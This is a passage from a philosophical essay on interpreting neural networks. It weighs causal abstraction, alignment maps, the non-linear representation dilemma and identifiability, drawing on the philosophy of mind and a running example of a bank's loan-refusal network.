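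In an autonomous subspace, closure gives such a machine its rule for the next state, z′ = h(z, u), and output screening gives its rule for the output, g(z). The main difficulty is that the subspace's coordinates are weighted sums of the same 4,096 units, so they are not separate parts in the ordinary sense. Geiger, Harding and Icard allow a re-description that removes this difficulty by treating directions as variables in their own right.

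Stephen Stich had gone further in *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983), arguing that psychologists should classify mental states by their causal relations to stimuli, behaviour and one another, and leave content out of their theories. One of his examples was Mrs T, an elderly woman with severe memory loss who still said that President McKinley had been assassinated but could not say whether he was dead. Stich thought there was no clear answer to whether she believed he had been assassinated, because people describe a belief by comparing the believer with themselves, and she had lost most of the beliefs that normally go with this one. Her remark still had definite causes, which a syntactic theory could describe.

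This argument is stronger for neural networks than for people, because networks differ from us in more ways than Mrs T did. If descriptions of content work only for minds similar to our own, a component may lack a label because our vocabulary is limited. In that case, it would be odd if the component's causal role stopped explaining the network's behaviour just because we had no label for it.

Defenders of content, such as Zenon Pylyshyn, have argued that syntactic theories miss important generalisations. One person sees flames, another smells smoke and a third hears a shout of "fire", and all three leave the building. Their internal states may have little in common except that each represents a fire. Similarly, if the bank's next network also used an unlabelled subspace, a researcher might need a label to state briefly what the two had in common. This is a good reason to keep looking for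 labels, but needing one to compare networks doesn't show that the first network's refusal lacks an explanation.

### A test from neuroscience

Neuroscientists and philosophers have had a related dispute about dynamical models, which describe how a few quantities change over time. A much-discussed example is the model that Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and Herbert Bunz published in 1985. People can wag their two index fingers symmetrically, like mirror images, or alternately. As they speed up, the alternating pattern suddenly gives way to the symmetrical one. The model describes this with a single variable φ, the relative phase of the fingers, which is 0 for the symmetrical pattern and π for the alternating one:

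dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

The ratio b/a falls as the fingers move faster. Near φ = π, a small disturbance ε changes at the rate (a − 4b)ε, so it dies away only if b/a is more than ¼. Below that ratio, the alternating pattern becomes unstable and the fingers switch.

*After the Philosophy of Mind* (Chemero and Silberstein, 2008) treats dynamical explanation as a distinct style of explanation and holds that a model like this can explain without describing a mechanism. *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (Kaplan and Craver, 2011) argues instead that a model explains a phenomenon, rather than redescribing it, only if its variables plausibly correspond to the components, activities or organisation of the mechanism behind it, and its equations to causal relations among them. The relative phase is a property of the finger movements that the model is meant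 to explain, and no part of the nervous system corresponds to it.

A subspace that researchers can intervene on satisfies both dynamicists and mechanists, provided it passes the checks for dormant pathways and other artefacts. It gives dynamicists a compact law, such as z′ = 0.8z in the three-unit network. It meets the mechanists' requirement because it is part of the machinery that produces the answer, and researchers can use swaps to test whether the dependencies are causal.

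Rabiza, in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, points out that mechanists already accept components whose existence researchers infer from their function. His main example is a group of circuits that detect curves in an image-recognition network. Engineers did not design these circuits, which formed only during training. This counts against the objection, which a strict mechanist might raise, that a direction spread over thousands of units is not a component. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, likewise argue that some neural networks count as mechanistic models of the brain under a suitable notion of mapping. Even a single unit is a number in a computer's memory, so a mechanist who accepts units as parts has already accepted some abstraction.

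Kaplan and Craver also think a model explains better as it includes more of the relevant details. Conditional irrelevance limits which details count as relevant. Once the coordinates are fixed, the values of individual units add nothing to an explanation of the bank's answer. Details of how the later layers turn the coordinates into an answer would add something, because they concern the network's organisation.

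Some philosophers would drop the mapping requirement. Meyer (2024) bases dynamical explanation on interventionism and argues that reducing a dynamical model to an underlying mechanism doesn't always improve it. By that standard, even the finger model explains something, since it implies that people could have continued to alternate their fingers if they had kept moving them slowly. The case for an opaque subspace doesn't depend on dropping the mapping requirement, because the subspace meets it.

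### Whether an unnamed variable only redescribes the behaviour

"The network refused him because his coordinates were in the refusal region" may still sound empty, like the claim by a medical candidate in a Molière play that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner warn of a similar problem, which they call the re-description fallacy. Describing a language model's behaviour as next-word prediction or matrix multiplication doesn't settle disputes about its causal organisation.

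The candidate's answer is empty because he can identify the power only by the sleep it produces. But the researcher calculates the coordinates from an earlier layer, before the network has produced an answer, and she can change them independently of everything else in that layer. Her claim that they determine the answer could have turned out to be false. The complaint that her explanation is empty would be fairer if the subspace were near the end of the network, where the decision is already stored.

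Physicists used temperature in much the same way before they knew what it was. Daniel Fahrenheit was making reliable mercury thermometers by the 1710s, and around 1760 Joseph Black measured how much heat different substances needed for the same rise in temperature. Many scientists then thought that heat was a weightless fluid. In 1822 Joseph Fourier published a detailed theory of how heat spreads through solids, based on an equation that for a thin bar reads

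∂T/∂t = k ∂²T/∂x²

where T is the temperature at position x and time t, and k depends on the material. Fourier declined to say what heat ultimately was. His theory nevertheless explained why a deep cellar stays cool in summer, and it survived when physicists replaced the fluid with the motion of molecules.

The history of temperature shows that a variable can explain things before anyone can say what it is. But Fourier did not know what temperature consisted of, whereas the researcher knows exactly what her coordinates consist of and lacks only an account of what they represent. Temperature doesn't represent anything, so its history can't show that an explanation can leave out what a component represents when it does represent something.

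Physicists also had evidence that temperature was more than a by-product of one instrument, because thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol or air gave roughly the same readings. The researcher can look for similar agreement by repeating her search from several random starting points. If the searches keep returning the same plane, she has more reason to think the network uses it. If each search returns a different plane that passes every test equally well, she has to ask how many other planes would have passed.

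## The objection that causal structure can be found anywhere

The researcher's worry about how many other planes would have passed her tests is an example of a more general objection. If anyone could find the right kind of causal structure in any system by choosing a suitable description, then finding it in the bank's network would explain nothing. Philosophers raised this objection against computational theories of the mind decades before researchers began training alignment maps.

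### Rocks, walls and clocks

In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a machine that steps through a fixed set of states. John Searle wrote in 1992 that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program.

Suppose a machine alternates between two states, A and B, and a rock's temperature over four minutes is 20.1, 20.4, 20.2 and 20.3 degrees. If we label 20.1 and 20.2 as A, and 20.3 and 20.4 as B, the rock passes through A, B, A and B, just as the machine does. This method works for any sequence of machine states, provided the rock is never in exactly the same state twice.

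The obvious reply is that the description covers only what happened. If someone had warmed the rock to 20.2 degrees in the first minute, it might not have moved to B in the second. David Chalmers developed this reply in 1996, but found that requiring the right transitions in hypothetical cases wasn't enough, because a system with a reliable clock and a dial could meet that requirement for every automaton that takes no inputs. He therefore turned to the combinatorial state automaton, whose state has separate parts, and required each part to have its own counterpart in the physical system.

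Causal abstraction compares a network with a simpler model under interventions on each variable. Even so, how much protection it offers against this objection depends heavily on which alignment maps a researcher may use.

### A theorem about neural networks

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the alignment map can be any reversible function, almost any algorithm is an abstraction of almost any network that gives the same answers. They assume five things:

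1. Someone could in principle list all the possible inputs one after another, as with sentences or digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different states at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some state that leads to it without a tie.
4. The network has enough layers and units to give each of the algorithm's variables a place in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in every layer.
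5. The network gives the algorithm's answer to every input.

These conditions aren't very demanding. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer, the usual kind of language model, almost certainly meets the second if its weights are exact real numbers chosen at random. Language models with large vocabularies can fail the third, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that such models can still produce nearly every word in practice.

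The network that adds three whole numbers illustrates the proof. Because there are far more real numbers than possible inputs, a reversible map can encode the whole input in every coordinate. When the input is 4, 5 and 6, each coordinate holds a code for all three numbers in order.

Now suppose the algorithm first adds the first two numbers and stores the sum. The researcher assigns this sum to one coordinate, then runs the network on a base input of 1, 3 and 5, replacing that coordinate with its value from a source input of 4, 5 and 6. One coordinate now holds the code for the source and the rest hold the code for the base. No input produces this combination, so the map's designer can choose which network state it corresponds to. The algorithm's output would be 9 + 5 = 14. The third assumption guarantees that there is a state from which the network also outputs 14, so the designer picks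 that one.

A rival algorithm might add the last two numbers first. It predicts 1 + 11 = 12 after the matching swap, so a second map sends the mismatch to a state from which the network answers 12. Both algorithms fit perfectly, whatever the network does between input and answer, because the designer of each map has already worked out the algorithm's prediction and the later layers only have to turn the chosen state into an answer.

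Sutter and colleagues compare this to an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples or that a learned map would work on new ones. So they tried to train such maps.

### Maps that fit untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues' first task was hierarchical equality, a more abstract form of the problem about two pairs of shapes and faces. The network receives four lists of four numbers and must determine whether the first two lists match if and only if the last two do. They trained a small network with three hidden layers of 16 units until it was over 99% accurate. They then tested two algorithms that store whether pairs match, using increasingly flexible alignment maps. The simplest map assigned variables to individual units, and the next allowed rotations, as in plain DAS. The most flexible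 was a reversible neural network, which they could make more powerful by adding layers or units.

With rotations, IIA fell sharply at the third layer. A researcher might have concluded that the network stores the comparisons early and then combines them. With the flexible maps, IIA was nearly perfect at every layer, so it gave no evidence of where the comparisons are stored. The most flexible map also exceeded 80% IIA on an untrained network with random weights.

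The second task was indirect object identification, which means completing sentences like the one about Mary, John and the drink. The algorithm's one variable records the order of the names. Sutter and colleagues tested it on four Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two larger models learn the task. Yet with a flexible map, IIA reached 100% in all four when their weights were still random.

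They also followed the alignment through training in the largest model, which began to get the sentences right at around step 3,000. A map with eight layers was nearly perfect from the start, so its score did not reflect this change. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training went on. The scores for rotations followed the model's performance much more closely and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

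These results go beyond the theorem, because networks with random weights don't meet its fifth assumption. They also show that a high IIA can depend almost entirely on the map. Sutter and colleagues call this problem the non-linear representation dilemma. A researcher who allows only linear maps may miss information that a network stores in another form, but one who allows any map can confirm any hypothesis. Researchers had a similar argument about probes, because a powerful enough probe can learn a task instead of detecting information the network already encodes. They never agreed on how powerful a probe should be.

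### Several explanations of one small network

The problem also arises without flexible maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues found many rival explanations using only individual units and groups of units. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, meaning every set of units and connections leading from the inputs to the output.

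They found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly when the rest of the network was deleted. On average, they could interpret a circuit's units as logic gates in about 536 ways. They also started from algorithms and looked for places in the network where interventions had the predicted effects. They tried only two of the 56 XOR formulas that the network was deep enough to compute. Both fitted perfectly, and there were 159 ways to place them in the network in total.

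As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for searches that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for searches that started from algorithms. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, but the reduction levelled off after about four functions. Méloux and colleagues also found at least 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

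Some of these explanations may be less incompatible than the totals suggest, because a network can compute several intermediate results at once and two formulas may each describe some of them. The test for circuits was also weaker than screening off. It required a circuit to give the right answers alone, but it didn't require the deleted parts to make no difference when present. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring researchers to give causal grounds for whatever they leave out, as the bank's researcher does when she resamples the complement.

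They also ask whether an explanation has to be unique. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but predict the same observations, and physicists find both useful. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network might likewise accept any of several explanations. But the refused applicant wants to know why the network refused him, and if two explanations disagree about what would have changed the answer, they can't both be right.

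### Two circuits with the same answers

Geiger, Harding and Icard give an example of two circuits that always produce the same answers but seem to reach them differently. Both solve the task with the shapes and faces. Each input is a 0 or a 1, and each gate compares two values and outputs 1 if they are the same.

In the first circuit, B₁ stores whether the shapes match and B₂ stores whether the faces match. The circuit then compares B₁ with B₂ to get the answer. In the second circuit, D₁ also stores whether the shapes match, but nothing reads it. The circuit computes the answer directly from all four inputs, stores it in D₂, and copies D₂ to the output.

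The first circuit is still recoverable from the second, because D₁ always equals B₁ and comparing D₁ with D₂ gives B₂. This re-description loses no information, so the first circuit is an abstraction of the second under the permissive definition.

The difficulty appears when an experimenter intervenes. Suppose the shapes match and the faces don't, so B₁ is 1, B₂ is 0 and the correct answer is 0. In the first circuit, setting B₁ to 0 makes the two stored values equal, so the answer changes to 1. In the second circuit, the equivalent intervention has to set D₁ to 0 and also replace the rule for D₂ with one that outputs 1 whenever the faces differ.

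| Intervention | Answer |
|---|---|
| First circuit, none | 0 |
| First circuit, set B₁ to 0 | 1 |
| Second circuit, none | 0 |
| Second circuit, set D₁ to 0 | 0 |
| Second circuit, set D₁ to 0 and replace the rule for D₂ | 1 |

The last intervention gives the predicted answer because the experimenter has added a comparison that the second circuit never makes. Geiger, Harding and Icard acknowledge the strong intuition that the second circuit doesn't implement the first.

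But they also see value in the theorem, because it provides a recipe for controlling a network through concepts that people understand and lets an experimenter change one variable while leaving the others as they were. On an interventionist view, that kind of control is a mark of a good explanation. The control is real, but anyone who follows the recipe must already know what the algorithm would do after each intervention. The recipe shows how someone could make the network behave like the algorithm, but not how the network produces its answers when nobody intervenes.

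### Allowing only linear maps

Most researchers already use linear maps, and these rule out the contrived description of the second circuit. A linear swap adds to the base state a change that depends only on the difference between the source and the base. Consider two swaps that should each change B₁ from 1 to 0:

| Base (D₁, D₂) | Source (D₁, D₂) | Difference | What must happen to D₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
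| (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) | Rise from 0 to 1 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | Fall from 1 to 0 |

Because the differences are identical, a linear map has to make the same change in both cases, so it can't raise D₂ in one and lower it in the other.

Sutter and colleagues have better evidence from trained networks. They used a task in which two algorithms always agree, because "(P and Q) or (Q and R)" is logically equivalent to "Q and (P or R)". They trained one network to store the intermediate results of the first algorithm in its second layer. Linear maps at that layer gave an IIA of 100% for this algorithm and about 75% for the other. For a network trained on the second algorithm, they gave 100% for the second and about 65% for the first. Non-linear maps fitted both algorithms almost perfectly in both networks, so only the linear maps identified which algorithm each network had been trained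 on.

There is also reason to expect networks to store information along directions, since a typical layer begins by taking weighted sums of its inputs and can easily use information stored that way. But networks don't have to store everything like this. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small recurrent networks that memorise a sequence by giving each symbol a direction and each position a different order of magnitude. If a symbol appears twice, both occurrences lie along the same line, so no subspace holds just one of them. As of August 2025, they knew of no pretrained large language model that had been shown to store a causal variable non-linearly.

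Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps too, but admit they can't justify this formally. Linear maps sometimes reached an IIA above the network's own accuracy, which suggests that even these maps can learn part of the task. The later work on parasite features also found rotations that linked unrelated directions. Requiring the map to be linear makes the objection much less serious, but a linear map can still fit a false hypothesis.

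### Requiring interventions that someone can carry out

The map in the proof needs an entry for every possible input and every combination of swaps, so nobody could build it for a real language model. A critic could reject the map on the statistician Paul Holland's 1986 principle of "no causation without manipulation". Woodward requires only that an intervention be possible in principle, so his version of interventionism doesn't support this reply.

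The flexible maps were hard to train. In repeated runs with five versions of the largest Pythia model, Sutter and colleagues found no alignment for one fully trained version, though they suspect that more careful training would have found one. In the hierarchical equality task, they also tested a third algorithm, which stores a copy of the first list of numbers. IIA stayed at around 50% with every kind of map, even though the network's states seemed to contain the list. They think the maps weren't powerful enough.

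However, most of their flexible maps worked, and anyone with a suitable computer can do the swaps. The practical requirement excludes the map in the proof but not the maps that fitted untrained networks. It would also make the truth of an explanation depend on how much computing power researchers have, and faster computers shouldn't make a false explanation true.

### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

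Sutter and colleagues first tested their maps on new sentences that could contain names from the training sentences. When they tested them only on names that were not in the training sentences, they could no longer find an alignment for the largest Pythia model with random weights. For the trained model, the flexible map still worked perfectly and the linear map worked reasonably well. Apparently, the map for the random network had depended on particular names, while the map for the trained network had used something more general.

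This is good evidence that testing on new inputs can separate a trained network from an untrained one. Such testing doesn't always separate two algorithms that might describe the same trained network. In the experiment with the two logical formulas, non-linear maps fitted the wrong algorithm even on examples that weren't used to train them. Those examples were of the same kind as the training examples, so a harder test would change something that had stayed the same between training and testing.

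Suppose every applicant in the researcher's sample has spent as long in their current job as at their current address. An account on which the network uses time at the address would predict its answers perfectly, even if the network uses only time in the job. The two accounts would predict different answers only for applicants whose two times differ, such as someone who has moved house without changing jobs. No finite set of applications can rule out every misleading association of this kind, but the researcher can deliberately break the ones she knows about.

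Geiger, Harding and Icard think the intuition about the two circuits comes from this. A description that depends on contrived interventions gives no reason to expect the circuit to handle new inputs, such as arrows in place of faces.

In 2025, Huang, Tao and colleagues directly tested this kind of prediction by trying to predict whether a language model would answer questions correctly, in tasks that included manipulating symbols, recalling facts and following instructions. They used linear maps to locate the variables of a causal model inside the language model. One prediction method then used interchange interventions to check whether the language model was using those variables on a new input. The other used the variables' values to predict whether the answer would be right. When the new inputs differed from those used to find the variables, both methods outperformed predictions from features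 chosen without regard to their causal role.

This supports the structural view, because the variables were useful for their causal role. But they also had labels, which helped the experimenters decide what a new version of the same task would look like. Without a label, the bank's researcher could still hold her plane and dividing line fixed and predict the answers to a new kind of application, perhaps for business loans. But she would learn only from the results whether her account extends that far.

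Sun and Toneva come closer to testing structure without labels. They compare altered models by checking whether a variant's internal states are closer to those of the model it came from or another model. The score is 1 if both outcomes are equally likely, as they should be when the two models work in the same way, and 0 if the variant is always closer to the model it came from.

To calibrate the method, they wrote six algorithms for deciding whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four sort the numbers first, and two look for duplicates by counting. They built 100 networks for each algorithm, all at least 96% accurate. Networks with the same algorithm had high similarity scores. Networks with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with the counting networks. So networks that gave nearly the same answers differed measurably inside. This counts against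 the claim that structure depends entirely on the observer. However, the method compares internal states and doesn't predict what a network will do with new kinds of input.

### What the evidence can identify

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available evidence is enough to determine it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply this idea to claims about what happens inside language models. They argue that evidence usually narrows the explanations to a set that all fit it equally well, and that researchers should say what is in that set.

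The set depends on which tests are available. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same. Only a magnet reveals the difference. Setting the first stored value to 0 distinguishes the two circuits in the same way, because it changes the first circuit's answer but not the second's. Joshi and colleagues add that such tests may reveal structure that people have no words for.

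Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger specify one such set exactly in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (October 2026). They consider a model whose coordinates fall into blocks, with one high-level variable for each block, and ask which reversible changes to the coordinates preserve the meaning of an intervention on a block. They prove that any reversible change within a block does, and so does moving coordinates to new positions, as long as the researcher keeps track of which ones belong to which variable. Every other reversible change breaks at least one possible abstraction built on those blocks.

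Their example of an unsafe change takes two binary values, x₁ and x₂, and replaces x₁ with a new value that is 1 when they differ and 0 otherwise. Setting x₁ to 0 then means copying x₂ into the new value, which no longer sets anything to a fixed value. The re-description that turns the second circuit into the first is unsafe for the same reason, since it mixes D₁ with D₂.

A particular claim can still hold after an unsafe change. If a high-level variable records whether two values in a block differ, flipping both does not change it, even when a value from another block determines whether they are flipped.

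In the bank example, the researcher can bend the axes of her graph as well as rotate them without changing the effect of an intervention on the whole plane. This guarantee no longer applies if she mixes the plane with its complement. The theorem also takes the blocks as given, so it doesn't establish whether her plane was the right block to choose. Zaghw and colleagues assume that each block already corresponds to a concept people can interpret, though their proof uses only the mathematical relations between blocks and variables, not their names.

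### Whether labels would help

Demanding labels, as someone who thinks explanations need human concepts might, would not answer this objection, because the theorem also applies to algorithms with meaningful variables. "The order of the names" is a clear label, but the algorithm that used it fitted language models with random weights.

A theory of what internal states represent could rule out some false matches only if it required more than the right causes and effects. Harding's conditions of information, use and misrepresentation don't exclude the contrived description of the second circuit because, as Geiger, Harding and Icard point out, the circuit meets all three if the experimenter is allowed to replace the rule for D₂.

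Labels can help answer the objection indirectly. A researcher can use them to choose a few plausible algorithms to test instead of thousands, and to find new inputs on which a false account would fail. In both cases, the evidence against the objection comes from the test result.

### A subspace found without a target algorithm

In the proof, the designer starts with an algorithm and builds the map to produce that algorithm's predictions. The argument doesn't apply in the same way to a search that isn't given an algorithm to match. For example, Huang and Hahn divided GPT-2's states into subspaces using a procedure that never used the model's answers. The procedure couldn't have been fitted to make one particular subspace control which years the model treated as valid, so the later swaps were a real test of whether it did.

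The bank's researcher had no hypothesis about income or debt, but she trained her plane to control the answer. Her hypothesis therefore amounts to a very simple algorithm, in which the application determines two numbers that determine the answer. This would have been trivially true if she had allowed any reversible map, because one coordinate could then have contained the whole state. A single number can record several others. For example, 0.1324 records 0.12 and 0.34 by alternating their digits.

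With a linear map, her hypothesis could easily have been false. For it to be true, changes outside one fixed plane in the 4,096-dimensional space must have no effect on the later layers, and there is no reason to expect this at an early layer of most networks.

Linearity also limits how many planes can pass. Suppose two different planes each screened off everything outside them, for every possible state of the layer. The researcher could then change anything outside the first plane without affecting the answer, and the same would be true of the second. By combining such changes, she could alter everything except what the planes have in common, which is at most a single direction, and the answer would stay the same. One direction would then be enough. If she has shown that one direction isn't enough, only one plane can pass.

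This argument requires her to test every possible state, including those that no application produces. If she uses only values from real applications, several planes may pass. In the three-unit network with the dormant pathway, both unit 3 and the illusory direction (1, 1, 0) passed when all the swapped values came from real inputs. The output is twice unit 2 plus unit 3, so only the direction (0, 2, 1), which includes the dormant unit, passes for every possible state. The stricter test therefore identifies what the later layers respond to, which may be more than the network ordinarily uses.

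The experiments with random weights suggest that the researcher should also repeat her search, with the same number of dimensions and the same amount of training, on a copy of the bank's network with random weights. Sutter and colleagues note that earlier researchers using established methods had sometimes scored above chance on untrained models. If she finds a plane in that copy that controls the answers just as well on new applications, her original result is weak evidence of what the network learned from the bank's data.
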